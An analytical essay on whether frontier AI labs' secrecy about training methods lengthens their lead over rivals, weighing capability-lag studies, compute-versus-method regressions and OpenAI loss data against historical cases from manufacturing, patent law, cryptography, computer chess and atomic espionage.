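The leading labs became more secretive in steps. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method in March 2023 and o1's reasoning in September 2024, and Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules by April 2025. If this secrecy slowed followers, their lag behind the leading labs should have grown after these steps. The lag between closed labs should have grown too, since they keep secrets from each other. Both lags should have grown most for methods that are hard to infer from the product.

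Among the closed labs, the lag has fallen. GPT-4 led for a year at the start of the secretive period, and no later model has led for nearly as long. This doesn't prove that secrecy has no effect, because other things changed at the same time. More companies could afford to train a frontier model in 2026 than in 2023. They also released models more often, and when labs release small improvements every few weeks, no model stays in front for long. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between major releases at 213 days up to mid-2024, 120 days in the first year or so of reasoning models, and 51 days for OpenAI and Anthropic since late 2025.

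For open models, the studies disagree. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up halves with each generation, falling from 8.5 months for o1-preview to 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. But measured from GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the latest catch-up took six months. Catch-up also hasn't become faster relative to how often the leaders release models. The 8.5 months covered about two release intervals at the time, and the 4.8 months covered almost three.

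AISI's hacking results also suggest that the lag is shrinking, but AISI warns that these results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out but "still significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

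Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. It calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months each month and disappear within a year. The calculation is simplified, and an extrapolation from it is weak evidence.

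*How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, and this growth is the best candidate for an effect of secrecy. It appears on both public and private tests, which share no questions, and it follows OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning. But January 2025 is also when DeepSeek released R1, matching a new kind of model unusually quickly. The gap was therefore exceptionally small at the start of the period, so a return to the usual lag would look like growth.

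The leaders' spending is another possible explanation. Epoch AI found that the difference in training compute between open and closed models has grown somewhat. It guesses that the difference in total compute has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability lag has been fairly steady. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese models may in fact be widening. Distillation keeps followers' scores up, which narrows the gap.

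No one can compare these figures with a lag from the years of open publication. Epoch AI's first analysis starts in January 2023, two months before the GPT-4 report. Epoch AI has since extended its index back to December 2021, but its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with any score from before 2023. GPT-3, the last OpenAI flagship with a published method, came out in 2020. Because the data begin when the secrecy does, they can show whether the lag changed as secrecy deepened, but not whether the first and largest move away from open publication affected it.

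The figures also start from public releases. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the public first got Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Fable 5, but 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The second figure, more than eight months, is a better upper estimate of Anthropic's lead. The real lead was shorter, because Moonshot also had its model before releasing it. If the leading labs hold their best models back for longer, their leads could grow without a change in the lag between public releases.

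The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a four-month lag used to equal 2.7 points and now equals 5. Followers who stay four months behind have sped up as much as the leaders, which would be difficult unless they were learning the leaders' new methods or finding equally good ones themselves.

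In the simple model of how secrets spread, ending publication added three months to a lead. An effect of that size could easily go undetected in these measurements, because the confidence interval in Epoch AI's first analysis is more than four months wide and one change in the matching rule moved the second result by two months. An effect of a year or more would be much harder to miss, and none of the series shows one.

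## How much of a lead comes from secret methods rather than computing power?

A follower can trail the leader because it lacks the leader's methods, because it has fewer chips, or both. Test scores can roughly separate these causes only when combined with figures for each model's training computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took this approach with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation. What they call secret sauce, a developer's ability to get better performance from the same computation, mattered mainly for small, cheap models.

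### Separating methods from computation

Most of the 809 are open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted them so that random guessing earns zero. For computation they multiplied each model's parameters by its training tokens and by six. They then fitted this equation:

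ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds. Log-odds suit test scores because gains become harder near 100%. Multiplying computation by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

The period term measures how much better models became from one period of the sample to the next with the same amount of computation, which the study treats as progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is a fixed amount added for each of ten large developers, relative to small ones. The remainder is whatever the other terms don't explain, and it is specific to each model.

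Any term can be converted into an equivalent amount of computation. The bonus for the last period adds 0.692 to the log-odds, and a tenfold increase in computation adds 0.789, so the bonus is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times the computation. A model scoring 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The bonus doubles those odds to 0.86, which corresponds to a score of 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

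| Difference | Equivalent computation | A score of 30% becomes | A score of 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek instead of a small developer | 2.3 times | 36% | 84% |
| Last period instead of the first | 7.5 times | 46% | 89% |
| OpenAI instead of a small developer | 10 times | 49% | 90% |
| A model at the 90th percentile instead of the 10th, after allowing for developer and period | 41 times | 60% | 93% |
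| Microsoft instead of a small developer | 60 times | 64% | 94% |

These factors are large, but computation varied far more. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times the computation and scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The study estimates that computation added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, but that GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 short of what its computation, date and developer would predict.

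Methods mattered more lower down. Among the large developers, the computation needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold.

### Does computation still dominate after a closer look?

The share of performance attributed to computation depends on the baseline model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to computation, and both figures are consistent with a baseline model trained on about 10^18 operations. OpenAI's competitors all use far more computation than that. If a rival had a tenth of OpenAI's computation and DeepSeek's developer bonus, it would trail OpenAI by 0.79 in log-odds because of computation and by 0.52 because of weaker methods, a split of 60 to 40. If the rival had the same computation as OpenAI, methods would explain the whole difference.

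The computation figures are also uncertain. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, the study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. The site's figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is about 180 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote when GPT-4.5 came out that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, had meant roughly ten times the pretraining computation. If Karpathy is right, computation still contributed most of the 2.5, about 1.9.

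Mertens and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis without those 16 models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, at 73%, and computation contributes 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8. But their figure for V3, 10^25.8 operations, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion for each token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. With that correction, computation contributes only about 0.5, and most of the rise comes from something else. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be why its bonus is the smallest of the ten.

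The developer bonus also measures much besides secrets. Mertens and colleagues define it to include good datasets and teacher models, and a company that trains on a stronger model's answers gets credit for the result without having the teacher's computation counted. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on textbook-like passages written by larger models. Nvidia, the other developer with a bonus of about 60 times, made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs.

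The 50-fold saving at the 15% level ends with Minitron, a model Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one. The study gives Minitron 10^21.4 operations, which matches the 94 billion tokens Nvidia trained it on after the cut. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had already taken about 7 × 10^23 operations. Including those, Minitron needed more computation than the model it supposedly improved on.

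Microsoft and Nvidia also described these techniques publicly. The companies with the largest bonuses in the study had explained much of what they did, so a high bonus is poor evidence of a well-kept secret. Some of the bonus may come from tuning models to do well on tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the work with a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

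The estimates are almost uninformative for the labs with the most secrets to protect. OpenAI's bonus of 0.805 has a standard error of 0.692. Its 95% interval runs from about a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to more than 500 times that efficiency, and Anthropic's is nearly as wide. The study shows that developers differ, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic had any advantage in method.

A fixed bonus for each company would miss most of its secrets. If a lab has a valuable method for five months before everyone learns it, the method first raises the unexplained remainder for one or two of the lab's models, then counts as shared progress. The remainder is the largest component, accounting for 47% of the differences in scores across all 809 models, compared with 32% for computation. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder would include changes in a company's advantage over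 time, and that they had too few models to measure such changes.

The pattern of shared progress is also odd, because the whole 7.5-fold gain had arrived by the middle of the sample. The period term is 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for the period after that. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, offers a partial explanation. Developers with equal budgets got very different results, but the best score anyone could reliably reach with a given budget stayed about the same over time, except in mathematics. Typical developers may have been catching up with good practice while the best public practice hardly improved.

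The most serious omission is reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, because they had no figures for the computation such models use while answering. With these models included, progress at the frontier depended less on computation, though computation remained the largest factor. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an idea of what the sample lacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Epoch AI's capability index and o3 scored 149. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, that is about a year and a half of progress, much of it from reinforcement learning, which required know-how as well as computation.

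So the finding holds for comparisons across years or between large and small developers. Nobody reached the 2025 frontier on a small laboratory's budget, whatever their methods. But the finding does not apply to comparisons among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have broadly similar resources and hide their methods mainly from each other.

### Can copying make up for fewer chips?

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. According to Epoch, that depends on whether these approaches help the smaller lab more than the leaders. If a method doubles everyone's efficiency, the leaders still have ten times as much effective compute.

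Copying tends not to make up for a shortage of computing power, because large labs also read the papers of small ones and hire their researchers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need, say, three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps the poorer lab nearly enough to offset a tenfold gap in computing power.

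Epoch AI also does not expect poorer labs to invent faster. A shortage of chips pushes them to economise, and a risky idea costs less to try in a small training run than in a giant one. But experiments require computing power, and rich labs can pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Only distillation clearly favours labs that are behind, though probably by less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the outcome.

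Secrecy can still be useful against a poorly funded rival. If methods become three times as efficient each year and a rival is nine months behind on all of them, it needs about 2.3 times as much computing power to get the same results.

| Rival's computation | Total handicap in effective compute | Share due to methods (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 2.3 times | All |
| Half | 4.6 times | Just over half |
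| A tenth | 23 times | About a quarter |

A lab's lead over a rival with much less computing power comes more from its chips than from its secret methods, but when the two have equal computing power, any lead has to come from secret methods.

The measured lags are shorter than a tenfold gap in computation would imply. If the leaders' training computation grows fourfold a year and their methods improve threefold, their effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the computation should then trail by about 11 months. Most recent estimates put the lag at four to seven months, which corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only 2.3 to 4.3 times. Part of the discrepancy may come from distillation and from tests that overstate the followers' abilities. Epoch AI's tenfold figure also describes spending on all computation, and the gap between single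 training runs is smaller. Even so, a large advantage from secret methods, beyond the leaders' advantage in chips, seems unlikely unless distillation is hiding it.

A start-up called Magic is a possible counterexample. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that produced a model matching DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model (the model after pretraining and before post-training) with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. A model from a run ten times as large, which cost about $4 million, predicted unseen text better than any public base model the company tested. Magic estimates that matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million.

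An advantage of that size would more than cancel a tenfold shortage of chips, but it varies with the type of text. Measured against V4 Pro, it ranges from 21 times on mathematics papers to 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic concentrates on programming and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news, so a company building a general assistant would probably gain less. Magic could compare itself only with open-weight models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not let outsiders test their base models, and those companies may have equally good recipes.

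Magic's result also suggests that such an advantage would be hard to leak in full. The company started with a few big ideas, but its gain came from tens of changes to the architecture, the learning method and the data, whose effects multiplied. A departing employee could explain one of these changes in a short conversation. To reproduce the whole gain, a rival would need most of them and would also have to find the errors that spoiled Magic's early training runs.

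### Methods that need a large training run

Dividing a lead into methods and computing power assumes that a method helps equally at every scale. Davidson gives mixture of experts as an example of a method whose value depends on scale, and some methods even do harm in small training runs. Conversely, Magic found that many tricks that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones.

The study can't cleanly separate such methods from computing power. If a method starts to help once a lab trains a larger model, the regression attributes the gain to computation. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of computation change between periods. The estimated effect rose from 0.64 to 0.80 per tenfold increase in computation. The rise was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty is large. If the estimate is right, progress between the first and last periods was worth about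 ten times more to a model trained with 10^25 operations than to one trained with 10^20.

Small experiments can also miss gains that appear only at large scale. Patel and Han credited most of the progress since 2019 to data, but their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and GPT-4 reportedly took about two million times as many. A design that helps only at GPT-4's scale would have added nothing to their figure for model recipes.

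Davidson thinks the distortion depends on how one measures progress. He guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, too short a time for their computing power to grow enough to matter much. The labs' private records could therefore be a better guide to a method's value than outside studies that span several years.

A leak of a scale-dependent method mostly helps the richest labs, and the regression is least informative about those labs.

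### Do OpenAI's loss figures reveal hidden methods?

In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, information that frontier labs rarely release. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over every token in the sample.

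According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Almost all of the later improvement came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

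Either a secret advance in method or a much larger training run would produce such a bend. Under the scaling that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 90 times as much computation. The computation needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the irreducible part, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss for this sample.

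| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 73 times |

Computing power that grows fourfold a year increases 64-fold in three years. Even the highest of these figures is therefore close to what ordinary growth in computing power since GPT-4 could produce without any improvement in method.

The explanation from gw, that OpenAI neglected pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, fits the timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, and it dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. GPT-6.2 Astra came roughly five or six months after Spud. That is long enough for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI also used chips that it had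 not been fully using before.

This explanation still includes unpublished methods, since two years of research must have produced something. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI also credits its programming agent Codex with contributing to some pretraining insights. The size of the gain is missing. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show how much less computation OpenAI now needs for a given loss. Competitors would also learn from that chart how good OpenAI's methods are.

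The bend may be partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the measurement doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens after GPT-4. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the bend is an artifact, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

### Have rivals kept up with OpenAI's pretraining?

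We can't tell directly from the loss figures how much of a lead comes from secret methods rather than computing power. Loss also falls over time in the curve Kaplan published for Anthropic, but rivals can't test their models on OpenAI's private code, and Mowshowitz notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because their tokens and data differ. Magic's measure, bits per byte, removes the differences in tokens, so the labs could compare their results if they agreed on a common private sample.

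Even on a common sample, the gap between two labs' losses could shrink without the rival catching up in effective compute. Under Fogelson and colleagues' scaling, a lab with ten times a rival's effective compute has about 30% less reducible loss. If the rival's reducible loss is 0.40, the leader's is 0.28, a gap of 0.12. When both have halved their reducible losses, the gap is only 0.06, although the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

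OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend, but two capability indexes, which give a rougher comparison, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a December METR note on this discrepancy. METR tentatively suggests that it arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning.

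Loss also misses a large share of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same loss. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed labs. If it does, a rival could match OpenAI's pretraining and still fall behind, or lag in pretraining and make up the difference afterwards. The short leads and lags of 2026 suggest that nobody has fallen far behind overall, but they cannot show whether OpenAI leads in pretraining specifically.

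The clearest sign of a long delay between leading labs concerns reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the capability trend by company. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while progress at Anthropic doubled in speed only in late 2025. The writer suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speedups, reaching Anthropic about a year later.

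Secrecy about the basic method can't explain most of that year, because DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025 and Anthropic released its own reasoning model that February. Anthropic may have lacked chips, practice problems or the know-how to run reinforcement learning at scale, or it may have had other priorities. Of these, OpenAI's secrecy could have kept only the know-how from Anthropic.

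## What happened when other fields kept their methods secret?

Frontier labs have kept secrets for only a few years, and outsiders rarely learn when a lab first had a method. Manufacturers, governments and chess programmers have done so for longer, and in some cases historians know both when someone found a method and when outsiders got it.

### Why manufacturers value secrets that leak

The economist Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something new. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

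Rivals then had to turn what they knew into a product. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legally imitating a product cost 65% as much as the original development and took 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how from related work that its patents did not reveal.

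A lead can therefore outlast the secret behind it. Suppose a company spends three years developing a product, and a rival learns the details a year after the company finishes. If the rival starts then and needs 70% of the original time, it catches up about three years after the company finished. Secrecy accounts for only one of those years. A rival that heard about the project early and started at once would catch up sooner.

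Managers nevertheless rated secrecy highly. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994. They asked managers to give the share of innovations for which each kind of protection had effectively preserved the firm's competitive advantage.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
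| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

A secret that lasts a year can be well worth keeping. For example, a company that earns $10 million a month without a rival and $4 million a month with one gains $72 million from another year without a rival. It can also use the time to build factories and win customers. Secrecy is also cheap, as a manufacturer of communications equipment told Cohen and colleagues.

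Patents, the main legal alternative to secrecy, also gave weak protection. In Mansfield's sample, rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. A patent also publishes the invention, and for two of the products that firms had left unpatented, a patent would have made imitation cheaper.

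The survey records managers' opinions and counts innovations without regard to their value, but its contrast between products and processes is still useful for thinking about AI. Secrecy was clearly the best protection for processes, which competitors cannot buy and take apart. A model is a product and the way a lab trains it is a process, so the survey fits the earlier point that training tricks are easier to hide than new abilities.

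Other industries also became more secretive before AI companies did. In a similar survey in 1983, secrecy ranked among the two best ways to protect new products in none of 33 comparable industries, but by 1994 it did in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that stronger competition might have contributed.

### Two changes in patent law

Two changes in American patent policy give better evidence than a survey, which cannot show how quickly rivals would have followed if a firm had published. The changes are useful because each altered how long inventions stayed secret for reasons that had little to do with any one inventor.

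During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have spent five years in secret, and one from early 1945 less than a year. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy lasted.

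The secrecy orders seem to have worked. Gross tracked words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common in other patents, or in books, than new words from open patents, even though the secret patents covered more important inventions on average and their vocabulary should have spread faster. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed high. The chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from open patents.

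Secrecy also held back later inventors. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract later citations than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same difference among open patents. Gross found no such effect for the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with suppliers. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed other inventors rather than permanently deprived them of the ideas. The harm to the firms themselves lasted longer. Those with a high share of secret patents were less likely to patent in the same fields even in the late 1950s, especially if they were small.

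This is good evidence that people can keep thousands of technical secrets for years, but in this case they did so during a war and under threat of prison. The absence of new words from books doesn't show what foreign engineers knew, and the citation record is incomplete because the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947.

Congress later reduced patent secrecy. American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the office generally had to publish after 18 months, though inventors could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad. According to CEPR, a network of economists, 26 Nobel laureates had opposed early publication because they thought it would stifle invention.

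Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this with 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003. Each had a European "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which published applications after 18 months throughout this period. A change that affected the American applications but not their twins probably came from the new rule.

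After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that fewer firms were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. Distant but related patents overlapped more, perhaps because inventors were borrowing from less similar work. The effects were largest in fields where many applicants opted out of publication, presumably because secrets were worth more there. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical inventors also licensed their inventions about ten months sooner.

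The Nobel laureates' fear seems to have been misplaced. Firms whose patents the rule made public about 16 months sooner than average raised their research spending by 4%. But patent holders can still sue imitators after publication, which an AI lab that publishes a training method usually can't do. The finding that publication speeds up later work is therefore more relevant to AI than the finding that it encourages research.

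Hegde and colleagues' published version (2023) reports that the rule brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half, rather than the two years in the working paper. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found a gap of similar size between papers and patents. Scientific findings most often took 3.3 years to spread from one firm to another, while technology took 4.8 years. Firms publish both papers and patents, though, so the difference may reflect the kind of knowledge as much as its openness.

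### Three secret algorithms

Patents cover everything from drugs to engines. A few well-documented cases concern algorithms, which need no factory and can fit on a page.

The first case is public-key cryptography. In older systems, a sender and a receiver need the same secret key and must find a safe way to share it. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, realised that the receiver could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis could not find suitable mathematics, but Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, did in November 1973, reportedly in about half an hour.

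The secret was compact enough to show with a toy example. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Finding the second exponent, 7, requires knowing the two primes. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a suitable number hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

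In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way for two people to agree on a key. The agency kept all of this secret until 1997, when the ideas were already famous under other names. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found their version of Cocks's method in 1977.

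Shamir later helped end a secret that had lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that appear in the output more often than chance predicts reveal parts of the key. The National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about the attack, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990. Four years later Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed that IBM had already known about it when designing the cipher.

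The whole DES cipher had been public since 1975, including the tables that IBM had adjusted to resist differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders could see that the tables were not random, but for 15 years they could not work out why, and many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

Vasik Rajlich released the chess program Rybka in December 2005, and it soon led the rating lists. He kept its source code a commercial secret and disguised the program's reports of how far ahead it was searching. In 2007 another programmer released Strelka, which reproduced much of the first Rybka. Rajlich released the much stronger Rybka 3 in August 2008. In May 2009 anonymous programmers published the code of Ippolit, which Rajlich described as a reverse-engineered Rybka. Houdini, a newer program that drew on Ippolit, took first place in 2010.

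| Secret | Holder had it | Outsiders had it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.5 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | 16 years |
| First Rybka | December 2005 | 2007 | About 18 months |
| Rybka 3 | August 2008 | May 2009 | 9 months |

The chess program Rybka stayed ahead of its rivals for more than four years, although no version's methods stayed secret for even two years, because its developer, Vasik Rajlich, improved it faster than others could reverse-engineer it. He had also started from public work. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association ruled that he had copied from Crafty and Fruit, two older programs with publicly readable code, and stripped Rybka of its world titles. Rajlich denied copying.

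Differential cryptanalysis remained secret more than four times as long as Cocks's method, although the organizations that held the two secrets had much in common. At both, few staff could take such knowledge to a competitor, and disclosing it could be a crime. Expense didn't prevent outsiders from making either discovery, since a good mathematician with a modest computer could have done so.

The main difference was what outsiders were looking for. By the mid-1970s, anyone who thought about computer networks could see that strangers would need a way to share keys. Diffie and Hellman were working on the problem, and so was Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley student who did not yet know them. Far fewer people outside government studied how to break ciphers, and they had no sign that a general attack existed. They found little encouragement in DES, because IBM had designed it to withstand that attack.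 Academic researchers made progress once their field had grown and they had weaker ciphers to practise on.

Rybka's secrets lasted the shortest time because every customer had a complete copy of the program. Other chess programmers had it on their own computers, knew it contained something valuable, and could test each guess about how it worked by playing games overnight.

### What did the atomic spies save?

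The atomic bomb is the best-studied case of a stolen method. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies made up less than 0.1% of the American project's staff but passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Getting the design from two sources reassured the scientists that it was not an American trick.

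Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so spying saved two or three years. Michael Gordin points out that Soviet scientists checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time at all, though the data certainly spared them a good deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* acknowledges that Holloway's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but leans towards it because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

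If Holloway is right, spying cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. Four years was still a long lead, given how much the spies had delivered. Most of the American effort, however, had gone into producing the uranium and plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to build its own industry to do the same.

The stolen plutonium bomb design also helped with a shortage of materials. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. A uranium bomb would have been slow and expensive to make from the poorer ore that remained, but that ore was good enough for producing plutonium. The design therefore weakened the embargo, much as a more efficient training method can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

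The Americans disclosed a good deal about the bomb themselves. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, their government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out the most sensitive details but showed how large the effort had been and which approaches were promising. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered the technical details the real secret. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin finds them "more right than wrong".

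Ceasing to publish could itself alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that their authors were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

The cases differ in how easily people could take a secret to a rival, how many rivals were trying to discover it, what those rivals could examine, and how expensive it was to test a guess.

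| Case | Could staff join a rival? | Rivals looking | What rivals could examine | Cost of testing a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Yes | Several | The product | Moderate |
| Public-key cryptography | Hardly | A handful | Nothing | Very low |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Hardly | Very few before the 1980s | A cipher built to resist it | Low |
| Rybka | No, one main author | Many | The whole program | Very low |
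| Atomic bomb | No, but some spied | One main rival | The explosions and an official report | Enormous |
| Frontier AI | Yes | About ten | The model's answers, or its weights if open | From very low to tens of millions of dollars |

Ordinary manufacturing is the closest match to frontier AI overall. In both, researchers can move between competitors, several well-funded rivals want the same results, and anyone can buy the product. Mansfield's figure of a year is a sensible starting point for how long a lab's secrets might last. Some should leak faster, because a lab that already has chips can try a new idea in software without building a factory. Manufacturing may also help explain why a lab would work to protect a secret for only a few months.

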